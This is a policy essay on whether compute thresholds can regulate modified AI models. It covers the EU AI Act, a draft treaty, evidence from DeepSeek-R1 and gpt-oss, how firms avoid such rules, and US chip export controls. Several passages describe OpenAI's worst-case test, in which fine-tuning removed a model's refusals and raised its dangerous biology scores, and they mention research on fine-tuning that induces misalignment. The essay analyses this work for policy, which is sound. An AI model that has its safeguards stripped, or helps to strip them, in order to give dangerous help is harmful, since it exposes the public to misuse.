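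According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on its public version of the index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 represent roughly a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

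*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* concludes more broadly that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than R1 is, because OpenAI has not published how much compute its reinforcement learning used. If it used a lot, a threshold that counted that compute would have registered the change.

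### Abilities copied from another model, and changes without training

DeepSeek also used R1 to improve six smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had released. It collected 800,000 examples and fine-tuned each model on them for two or three passes. If the examples averaged 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI guesses, one pass was 6.4 billion tokens. For the largest of the six, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, three passes come to 6 × 70 billion × 19.2 billion, or about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training that model had taken roughly twice as much compute as training V3, so the fine-tuning used about 0.13% of the original training compute.

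Epoch AI concludes from DeepSeek's work that a limited amount of fine-tuning on written-out reasoning can make a base model a competent reasoner. This is a form of distillation, and a compute threshold measures it badly because the ability comes from compute used on a different model, which the Commission does not count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the older example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

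Distillation may also affect competition between countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, because Chinese laboratories also follow through published research, hired expertise and theft.

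Some changes use no training compute. Researchers can compare them with training by estimating how much more compute the original model would have needed to perform as well without the change. In a rough 2023 calculation listed by Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most individual improvements made after training were equivalent to using 5 to 30 times the original training compute. A new way of prompting a model, or a tool that it can call, could therefore be equivalent to five times the original training compute and still count as zero towards a threshold of one-third of that compute.

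### OpenAI's worst-case test

The best evidence for using training compute as a proxy comes from OpenAI. In August 2025 the company was about to publish the weights of two gpt-oss models, which would let anyone modify them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical experts, strong training methods and a compute budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

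The modified model scored higher than the original on many biology tests. But it scored lower than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and led by only a single point on that one. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The modified model usually scored slightly higher than the best open-weight models from other companies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

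If experts with that budget could not make the model dangerous by OpenAI's definition, a hobbyist with a rented chip almost certainly could not. A regulator concerned only with dangerous abilities could then leave small changes to that model alone. Some cheap additions also achieved little. For example, having the model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer did not raise its scores on two biology tests.

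The study's findings on safeguards are less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues used a further stage of training to remove almost all of the model's refusals without losing its general abilities. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version outscored human experts. The gain came partly from new ability and partly from willingness to answer, but this difference would hardly matter to a member of the public with bad intentions.

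OpenAI also had an interest in the answer, because it was deciding whether to release its own product. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, ran further biology tests with the company, in which the modified model performed about as well as o3. The study covers one model from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so a reassuring result for gpt-oss may not apply to them.

DeepSeek's modest training run transformed V3 into R1, while OpenAI's costly effort changed gpt-oss only moderately. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment, which is why Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic general gains. V3 had not yet had the reasoning training that produced R1. If this is right, how much a modifier can gain depends heavily on what the original developer had not already done, and the ratio of new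 compute to old does not measure that.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki similarly describes the large first training run as creating abilities that later techniques draw out. On this view, the compute used to train the original model is a reasonable guide to the worst that modifiers could do with it, but the compute used for a modification poorly indicates how close they have come to that worst case.

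### How a fixed limit loosens over time

Developers learn every year to get the same ability from less compute, so a limit that nobody changes becomes more permissive. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a fixed limit L allows what would have taken this much compute when the limit was set:

L × rᵗ

If what a given amount of compute can achieve triples each year, as is often assumed, a fixed limit allows 27 times as much after three years. The 10²³ FLOP allowed by MIRI's cap on post-training would then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, which is nearly as much compute as the whole training run of DeepSeek-V3.

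The estimate of 3× a year is probably too low. The same Epoch AI newsletter gives a best guess of 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", mainly because companies rarely disclose training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability, and gets 60× with one way of weighting the results.

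Controlled experiments give lower numbers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total is about 44 over six years, or a factor of 1.9 a year. Epoch AI describes another experiment that yields 2.23 a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, though this figure is extrapolated from runs at least 100,000 times smaller.

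| Source of the rate | Fall in compute per year | What a fixed limit allows after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9× | 7× |
| Extrapolated experiment in Epoch AI's newsletter | 2.23× | 11× |
| Older, often-used estimate | 3× | 27× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1,000× |
| Epoch AI, 80% range | 2× to 50× | 8× to 125,000× |
| MIRI, one weighting | 60× | 216,000× |

Some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older language model design with the modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A compute cap would keep modifiers to run sizes where these savings are smaller, so it might weaken more slowly than headline rates of algorithmic progress imply. This doesn't apply to better data, which modifiers can use in a run of any size.

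A regulator of modifications needs to know the rate of progress in post-training, which none of these figures quite measures. Epoch AI found too little public data to estimate it. The evaluation nonprofit METR has published the most recent sign of a change in pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. That rate cannot go into the formula, because a lower loss can come from a bigger training run as well as from better methods. If better methods explain much of it, any limit set before 2026 is now loosening faster than its drafters expected.

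The Commission's threshold for modifiers is a share of the original compute, so it also rises as models grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a third of a leading model's compute is about 125 times as many FLOP after three years, and each FLOP achieves more.

A limit set as a fraction of the original training compute allows larger changes to older models, because training methods improve over time. If training efficiency triples each year, modifying a three-year-old model with just under one-third of its original compute would be equivalent to up to nine times the original training. The real advantage would be smaller, because the modifier mostly has to keep the old model's design.

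Compute thresholds for whole models are also becoming less reliable. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less. If those figures cover all of the training, most of a leading company's models from that year fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

A regulator could lower a threshold on a schedule. To keep pace with a threefold yearly rate, it would have to halve the threshold about every seven and a half months, and with a tenfold rate, about every three and a half. Each cut would also cover more harmless changes, unless the compute used for those changes was falling at the same rate.

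### Other things a law could measure

Williams and colleagues list about a dozen other criteria for deciding which modifiers a law should cover. The table shows the main ones and the changes that each would miss or misjudge.

| Criterion | What it misses or misjudges | Known before the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the modifier's business | Dangerous changes by small groups; size has little to do with risk | Yes |
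| Control of the weights | Fine-tuning through an API; burdens harmless work on open models | Yes |
| Cost of the change | Cheap removal of refusals | Roughly |
| Type of change, such as altered safeguards | How far the change went; techniques invented later | Yes |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Small harmful datasets; added tools | Usually |
| Kind of data, such as data on chemical weapons | Harm from data that looks unrelated, such as flawed code; hard to classify | Yes |
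| Gain in tested ability | Whatever the tests leave out | No |
| Gain expressed as extra training compute | The same, and it is hard to calculate | No |
| Rise in the cost of running the model | Changes that do not make answers longer | No |

The criteria that a modifier can check beforehand mostly describe what went into the change, while those that track the risk most closely require testing the finished model. Of the criteria that can be checked beforehand, the type of change is the most useful. Modifiers know whether they are removing refusals, and a duty that depended on this would cover that modification, the cheapest dangerous one, however little compute it used. The duty would also apply to researchers who remove refusals to study them, and it would miss Betley's insecure-code experiment, because nobody there set out to alter a safeguard.

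Another candidate is pretraining loss, which Pachocki wants AI companies to use as a shared measure for pacing the development of new models. It is a closer measure of ability than compute, but it is no use for modifications because it describes a model before reinforcement learning or any later change. GPT-4o and o3, for example, are practically the same model by this measure.

Williams and colleagues favour combining criteria. They would put duties on anyone who intentionally or knowingly alters a covered model's safeguards, and on anyone with other reasons to believe that a change could raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A regulator could publish signs of such a risk, including a warning from the original developer, a marked gain on tasks from high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. They suggest starting the compute threshold very high, for example at 10% of the threshold for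 covering original models. With the AI Act's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be 10²⁴, at least nine times the chip-time estimate of R1's compute. R1 would therefore have fallen below the threshold, and the regulator would have had to rely on the gain in ability.

They also suggest exempting modifiers when the original developer has shown that its model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. OpenAI's worst-case test is the kind of evidence the developer would need. One thorough test by a well-funded developer could spare thousands of modifiers from counting FLOP or scanning for consequences. The exemption would have to expire, because a test using 2025 methods does not rule out what modifiers can do with 2028 methods.

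### The measurement that would settle it

The dispute would be much narrower if researchers plotted the effect of many different modifications on a model's dangerous abilities against the compute each one used. The graph would show each modification's compute as a share of the original model's training compute, and how much the modification improved the model's scores on tests of dangerous skills.

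The researchers would have to test versions of both models without refusals, because otherwise a model that has merely stopped refusing would look like one that has learned something. They would also need original models at different stages of training, to check whether the gap between R1 and gpt-oss comes from what the first developer left undone. Behaviour needs a separate graph, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* offers a method for it. Its benchmark measures the change from the original model across eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and pairs each harmful dataset with a matching harmless one.

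A regulator would look mainly at the highest points for each amount of compute, because an attacker will choose the most effective method available. If those points stayed near zero up to one-third and then rose, the Commission's threshold would be well founded. If they rose steeply at 1%, the threshold would have to drop to about that level, and the graph would show how many harmless changes it would then catch. If high and low points were mixed at every level, no threshold would work well, and the argument for testing effects would be much stronger.

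Published cases provide only parts of this graph. The R1 step used roughly 1% to 3% of the original compute and produced a large gain, but DeepSeek measured mathematics, programming and general knowledge rather than dangerous skills. OpenAI came closer by plotting the modified model's biology scores against the number of training steps, and it could produce the first such curve by publishing how much compute those steps used.

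## How each kind of restriction can be avoided

Even if a regulator sets a compute threshold at exactly the right level, firms can avoid it by dividing one large change into several small ones, choosing a method that the regulator does not measure, or asking someone else to make the change. Firms can also avoid standards, often by carefully choosing how they describe their products.

Much of this avoidance is ordinary legal planning. Hacker and Holweg write that companies will, and should, arrange their roles and contracts to reduce the chance of counting as a provider. Regulators should therefore expect avoidance from respectable firms with good lawyers as well as reckless ones.

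### Three ways out of a law

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) look for loopholes that firms could use in the AI Act. They call the use of these loopholes "avoision", but they list only lawful conduct that defeats the Act's intent and saves the firm money, which is usually called avoidance.

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Fines for the most serious breaches reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A firm therefore has good reason to reduce its legal duties without openly breaking the law.

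Some firms try to avoid falling within the scope of a law. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Similarly, an AI company might have a person review its software's output before the final decision, then argue that the combined process is not an AI system under the Act. The reviewer may change very little, because people tend to rely too much on advice from AI.

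Another way to avoid a restriction is to claim an exemption. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under the scientific research exemption in the international whaling rules. The AI Act exempts some research and some open-source models, and a company could present commercial work as research or open source.

Other companies accept that the law applies but try to be placed in a category with lighter rules. Chrysler, for example, designed a 2001 car so that American regulators would class it as a light truck, which faced easier environmental requirements. Under the AI Act, the distinctions that matter most to someone changing a model are whether they count as a provider or only a user, whether the system is high-risk, and whether the compute used is above a threshold.

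Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoidance under the AI Act, which was then new, and took most of their precedents from other fields. Their taxonomy is a good guide to the methods firms have reason to try, but it cannot show how many firms try them.

A regulator can make an exemption harder to exploit by defining its terms. Yew and colleagues complained that the Act does not define a free and open-source licence, so a company could claim the exemption while withholding much of what makes openness valuable. The following month, the European Commission supplied a definition. It excludes licences that allow only research use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. A model also does not qualify if people can use it only on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded website. However, a company can still publish a model that few others can afford to run.

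The research exemption is harder to fix. Developers routinely try updated models on real users before a full release, by sending some users to the new version or giving selected customers a private preview. The Act exempts testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions, and CERRE finds the boundary unclear. If regulators read the exemption loosely, a firm could keep a modified model in "preview" for a year, while a strict reading could impose the full set of duties on a week's trial with 200 users. The Act provides a regulated route for real-world trials of high-risk systems. A similar route for general-purpose models would be sensible, but it would need supervision.

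### Stopping just below a threshold

A firm that planned a fine-tuning run at 36% of the original compute can cut it to 33% and stay below the Commission's threshold. Firms can do this with any fixed threshold. It does little harm by itself, since the resulting change is slightly smaller and of a size the drafters had already accepted.

The European Commission's 30% tolerance for measurement error widens the gap, because a firm that reports 33% may have used 43%. If the firm also had to estimate the original compute, and the same tolerance applies, the true original figure may be 30% lower than the estimate. The true share could then be as high as 1.3 ÷ 0.7 × one-third, or about 62%.

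The firm has to believe its estimate and document its assumptions, but it can still choose among several defensible estimates. A regulator could instead compare the top of the firm's range with the threshold. A firm with an honest estimate of 27% would then count as using 35% and become a provider. Few modifiers come close to these figures, so this change would burden few firms at present. The Commission has not said whether the tolerance applies to both estimates.

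### One change in three parts

A firm wants to fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters. The developer used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the model on 15 trillion tokens. Training it on another 9 trillion tokens would use 60% of the original compute and make the firm a provider. To avoid this, the firm splits the training into three runs of 3 trillion tokens, each using 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 20% of the original compute.

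| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added so far, as a share of the original compute | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| This run, as a share of the compute behind the model it started from | 20% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| All training compute so far, in FLOP | 7.56 × 10²⁴ | 8.82 × 10²⁴ | 1.008 × 10²⁵ |

Someone could modify a model in three training runs, each using less than one-third of the original model's training compute, though any two together exceed that. The European Commission's final guidelines include no rule on adding up successive modifications. They compare the compute used for "the modification" with the compute of the original model, so it is unclear whether three runs count as three modifications or one.

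If one firm planned all three runs and released only the finished model, it would struggle to argue that it had made three modifications, because the public would have received only one modified model. The Commission could also look beyond the compute figure and consider whether the model's capabilities had changed significantly. The firm's argument would be stronger if it released a version after each run, several months apart. If three unrelated firms each did one run and published the result, none of them would have used more than 20%.

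A chain of firms could go further if each measured its change against the compute used for the model it received, because that amount grows with every change. If three firms in turn each added just under one-third, the total compute would reach about 2.4 times the original.

Splitting would have achieved much less under the April 2025 draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which set the ordinary threshold for modifiers at a fixed 3 × 10²¹ FLOP or so. Each of the three runs uses about 400 times that much compute, so the firm would have had to split its change into more than a thousand pieces to stay under the threshold.

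The third run also takes the total past 10²⁵ FLOP, by less than 1%, which would have triggered the draft's cumulative test. If a single firm had made all three changes, and knew or should have known how much compute the original developer had used, it would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risks, since the original developer had no duty to. The firm would have had to assess the whole model, not only its own changes.

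The Commission did not explain why it dropped this test, but part of it remains in the annex to the final guidelines. A developer who builds on existing weights has to include the compute used to produce them in the new model's cumulative total. The finished model therefore has a total of 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Act presumes that such a model carries systemic risk. But the duties fall on the model's provider, and whoever made the third run may not count as a provider. The Commission's general test covers significant changes in systemic risk, so the Commission could close this gap by treating the crossing of 10²⁵ FLOP as such a change, but it has not said that it would.

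The obvious fix is to add the changes together, as California does for a developer's changes to an earlier model. If several firms changed the model, each would have to give the next a record of the compute used, and the last could be held responsible for the others' changes. For example, if earlier firms had brought the total to 33% of the original compute, a hospital could cross the one-third threshold and become the provider by adding a small run. A regulator could prevent this by ignoring runs below 1% of the original compute, but a firm could then cross the threshold in 38 runs of 0.9% each.

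A regulator could instead add up only the changes of firms that act together. The European Commission says that when several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider. Adding up changes this way would not affect firms that modify a model independently, but the regulator would have to prove that the other firms had cooperated.

### Whether MIRI's cap applies per run

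In their commentary on the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe its thresholds in terms of the total operations used to train an AI. But the article that imposes the limits bans "any training run" above 10²⁴ FLOP and "any post-training run" above 10²³ FLOP, with no provision for adding runs together.

A laboratory could fine-tune an old model three times, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time for a total of 2.7 × 10²³, without any run breaking the post-training cap. However, inspectors approve runs of this size and could refuse the second after seeing the first.

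Inspectors don't check runs below 10²² FLOP, so eleven uninspected runs of 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP could together slightly exceed the cap. Sixteen H100 chips, about the most that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, could do them in around 11 weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. That much chip time is close to the highest estimate for turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1, although sixteen chips might be too few for a model that large.

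Scher and colleagues anticipated the same manoeuvre with hardware, and their draft forbids governments to break up clusters of chips to escape monitoring. A similar clause for training would need only a sentence, but it would have to total the training along each line of descent separately. If a popular open model and all its descendants shared a single allowance, it would soon run out, because thousands of unconnected people modify copies of the model. Even with separate totals, hobbyists doing small runs would have to keep records.

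### Methods that the measure leaves out

A compute limit gives firms a reason to shift effort to whatever the regulator does not count. Yew and colleagues mention distilling a small model from one above the threshold, and spreading training across many devices, which makes total compute hard to measure and gives the developer a plausible excuse for not knowing it.

The European Commission's exemption for publicly accessible generated data, which can be hard to tell from the rest of the internet, creates another gap. A developer close to 10²⁵ FLOP could publish its generated examples to lower its compute total. Competitors could then use the examples too, so few developers are likely to do this only to avoid the duties.

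The Commission has already closed one gap of this kind by counting the compute used to train each of the models behind a merged model toward its cumulative total. A similar rule for distillation would be less precise. If all the compute used to train the teacher counted, a model small enough for a phone could fall under the strictest duties because it had learned from a very large one. The Commission says that its list of exclusions, which includes the teacher's compute, may change. The presumption that Hacker and Holweg propose for distilled models is more precise, since a developer could rebut it by showing that the small model inherited little from its teacher.

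Yew and colleagues also suggest that a business might adjust the prompt instead of fine-tuning, then claim it has not substantially modified a high-risk system. This avoids a compute limit entirely but should work badly against the Act's own definition, because a prompt that makes a recruitment system mark down older applicants affects compliance as much as fine-tuning with the same result.

### Leaving the change to the original provider

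The one-third threshold applies only to outsiders, so a firm that wants a change using half as much compute as the original training can avoid it by asking the provider to make the change or by making the change as the provider's contractor.

Having the provider make the change is often harmless, and sometimes an improvement, because the provider already has duties and knows the model better than any outsider. It is more worrying when the provider's duties have not yet begun. Companies that released general-purpose models before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this grace period throughout such a model's lifecycle, so a provider that in December 2026 heavily retrains a model released in early 2025 can apparently still rely on it. An outsider who made the same change and exceeded the threshold would have a provider's duties at once.

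A customer who commissions the change and sells the result under its own name might still count as the provider. The Commission says that a firm is the provider if it has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market, but it does not say whether this covers a commissioned change to an existing model.

The draft's abandoned rule for providers' own changes would have fixed this. It set a threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so DeepSeek's R1 would have counted as a distinct model from V3, with separate documentation. But companies that retrain their models constantly would have faced new paperwork every few months, and they would have had a reason to split their changes to stay under the threshold. A less burdensome fix would still treat the versions as a single model but end the grace period as soon as the provider makes a large change.

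### Foreseeing everything

Changes that the provider of a high-risk system foresaw in its first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so providers have an incentive to describe future changes broadly. The vendor of a recruitment system could write that it will update the system "to improve performance, cover further occupations and use further sources of data", and later claim to have foreseen almost any change it makes.

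CERRE reads the Act more strictly, so that the provider must have assessed the change as well as mentioned it. The vendor's sentence would then protect almost nothing, because nobody can test a system on unnamed occupations. But the definition refers only to changes "foreseen or planned", so a vendor could argue that mentioning the change is enough.

Regulators could resolve this by requiring a description, a test and a pass mark for every change a provider wants to reserve. Providers would then reserve fewer changes and repeat the assessment more often, which would burden small providers most. An outside reviewer could also check the list of reserved changes, as the FDA does for medical devices. Yew and colleagues recommend independent assessments in general, but note that the Act's recitals limit them for now because certifiers lack experience. It will be unclear how specific a foreseen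 change must be until the Commission publishes its guidelines on substantial modification.

### Describing the purpose conveniently

A narrow description of a system's purpose saves the provider work, because it has fewer uses to test and a customer who goes beyond the description may become the provider instead. Yew and colleagues therefore expect some providers to deliberately anticipate few of the ways customers will use their systems. For example, if a vendor assesses its recruitment system only for entry-level jobs in clothes shops, a supermarket that uses it to hire shelf-stackers may take on the vendor's duties without knowing about them, and it may have no engineers to help carry them out.

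A company can also avoid some requirements by describing its product in very general terms. Education is one of the Act's high-risk areas, and Yew and colleagues describe a company that presents its product as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use. The product could then reach the same classrooms under fewer requirements.

Officials can use a company's advertising against both approaches. A company that sold licences to 300 schools with a brochure about marking homework will find it hard to claim that it didn't expect educational use. However, taking this reasoning further would make providers responsible for uses they cannot see, and some would respond by monitoring their customers or refusing to sell to schools.

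Hacker and Holweg point out that a firm can avoid the duties for general-purpose models by developing a narrow model, or by modifying a general one until it is narrow. The April draft of the Commission's guidelines treated a model trained only on code as probably too narrow to count as general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg objected that software runs in banks, hospitals and cars, so a model that writes it can affect all of them. In the final guidelines, the Commission removed the coding example and stated that "text" includes code. This makes narrowing a model a much less useful way to avoid the duties, though a model that can only transcribe speech is still exempt.

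### Classifying one's own system

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider decide that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work. A company might sell universities a program that checks exam scripts for missing pages before lecturers mark them, and reasonably classify it as preparatory. Successive updates could then add a summary of each answer, comments on the quality of the answers, and finally a suggested mark.

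CERRE explains that the rule on substantial modification by third parties applies only to high-risk systems. By classifying its program as low-risk, the company has also avoided the test that would have applied to these updates. The rule on changes of purpose could still apply, but each update looks like a small extension of the program's existing purpose, which is to help lecturers mark.

Under Article 80, a national market surveillance authority that disagrees with a provider's classification can evaluate the system and require corrective measures. But the authority must first learn about the system, and by then students may have received their marks. CERRE notes that the quality and documentation of the provider's original assessment are therefore very important.

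Independent checks on every classification would be more reliable, but the makers of thousands of harmless programs would have to wait while doubtful ones were examined. It would be cheaper to require providers to repeat the classification whenever an update adds a function, and to inspect a random sample of the results. People would still disagree about what counts as preparatory, and probably only decided cases can reduce that disagreement.

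### Arguing until the change is established

Standards give firms more to dispute than rules do, and resolving those disputes takes time. The European Commission must hear a firm before deciding, which is a proper protection, but a firm disputing whether its change was significant may keep selling the modified model until the dispute is settled, while its customers build products on it.

The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market. After a year of argument, a recall could mean switching off software that hospitals use every day, and regulators would understandably hesitate. The Commission has already made a related allowance by not requiring providers to retrain models released before August 2025 where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, as long as they disclose and justify this. The allowance is fair to companies that trained their models before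 the duties began, but it would be a bad precedent for changes made since.

The best fix is to keep a firm's duties in force during the dispute, as happens when a company contests the systemic-risk classification of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A firm that wins will have paid for work it was not required to do. Regulators could also offer to rule on a change before it is made, by a set deadline, but they would need enough technical staff to meet it.

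### Which firms each restriction restrains

Careful firms obey both kinds of restriction, but they risk doing more than the law requires. A firm can check that it is within a compute limit by multiplying three numbers, whereas it may have no comparable way to be sure that it meets a standard. Hacker and Holweg suggest that institutions may want to err on the side of caution and assume that significant fine-tuning makes them providers. Some firms will pay for unnecessary assessments, and others will leave a mediocre system unchanged.

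For a firm intent on avoiding a restriction, a bare threshold is mostly an engineering problem, such as how to do three training runs instead of one. Counting the runs together makes avoidance harder but still possible. A standard worries such a firm more, because an official may later look at the effect of the change and reject the plan. The vendor with the vague list of foreseen changes might learn that it has been selling an unassessed system for two years. But the firm has reason to worry only if someone outside it critically reads its assessment, stated purpose and classification. If the firm is the only judge of these documents, a standard may restrain it less than a number would. A number backed by an effect test or an anti-avoidance clause leaves the least room for avoidance.

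People who ignore the law do not calculate their compute or write assessments, so a rule's wording makes little difference to them. A compute threshold can help indirectly, because a training run large enough to cross it needs many chips, and the companies that supply or rent them may notice. Small changes are much harder to notice, and a better definition of "substantial" will not deter someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home to write malware.

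## What limits on other products show about avoidance

Most of the evidence so far on avoiding AI restrictions is about what firms could do, not what they have done. Regulators of computer chips, diesel cars and guns have dealt with manufacturers who designed products to get around a restriction. Their experience shows how well particular wordings worked, and how long officials took to respond when a wording failed. It cannot establish a general rule, partly because successful avoidance that nobody challenges leaves few records.

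### Export limits on AI chips

The United States restricts sales to China of the chips that companies use to train AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), part of the Commerce Department, set the first thresholds in a rule that applied to chips from 21 October 2022. A chip needed an export licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers the chip works on, so 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers gives exactly 4,800. The Bureau would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial.

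Nvidia's A100 chip scored 4,992 for performance and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia could avoid this requirement by lowering either figure. It sold China the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100. The H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, scores about 15,800, more than three times the performance threshold.

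The slower connection was a handicap, because the thousands of chips in a large training run constantly exchange results. But engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less. The Bureau concluded within a year that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

### The 2023 revision and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange condition, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more fell under the controls, however slowly it exchanged data. Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips around that condition, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

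The Bureau also added a measure called performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip scoring only 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Without this rule, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with three small ones scoring 1,600 each. That substitution resembles splitting a training run, but the regulators could identify the small chips by their density. Nobody has a comparable measure for fine-tuning, since a small run that is part of a larger plan can look the same as one that stands alone.

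The Bureau created a warning band below these thresholds. It covered data-centre chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. An exporter had to notify the government, which would decide within 25 days whether to require a licence. The new thresholds below 4,800 applied only to chips "designed or marketed" for data centres. This purpose test, added to a numerical rule, spared most gaming chips.

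According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the density threshold was meant to "preempt future workarounds". Nvidia then designed the H20, with a performance score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. These were 32 points and about 0.3 below the limits at which exporters had to notify the government, so Nvidia could export the chip without a licence or a notification.

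The H20 had much less raw computing power than Nvidia's best chips. An analyst quoted by Mobile World Live put its throughput at 14% of the company's high-end chip's. But it could read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3,350. Memory speed matters especially when a chip runs a finished model, because the chip has to read the weights again for every token it produces. Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips, but heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025) reports that they ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models.

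On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its speed of communication with other chips, or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds were based on neither. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which is a concern about how they would be used, not about a threshold the H20 had exceeded. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s.

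| Limit | How companies got round it | How long the gap stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: 4,800 performance and 600 gigabytes a second | A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 | About a year |
| November 2023: performance and density | H20, just below the warning band | Nearly 17 months |
| Sales to Chinese companies | Renting chips in other countries | At least three years |

The first gap closed for Nvidia on 23 October 2023, when the government began applying the main threshold to Nvidia's data-centre chips. The revised rule took general effect on 17 November. Companies could exploit each gap for less time than the table suggests, because they first had to design and manufacture a new chip.

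### The position in late 2026

The H20 restriction did not last. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration signalled in late July 2025 that it might allow sales again, as part of a trade truce with China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000, with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 falls below both thresholds, though it scores more than six times as much as the H20.

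A chip below the new thresholds still needs a licence. The exporter must show, among other things, that American customers will not face delays and that shipments to China will not exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from the shipments, and the exporter must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch. This last requirement lets officials ask why a company redesigned a chip, which the 2022 thresholds did not let them do.

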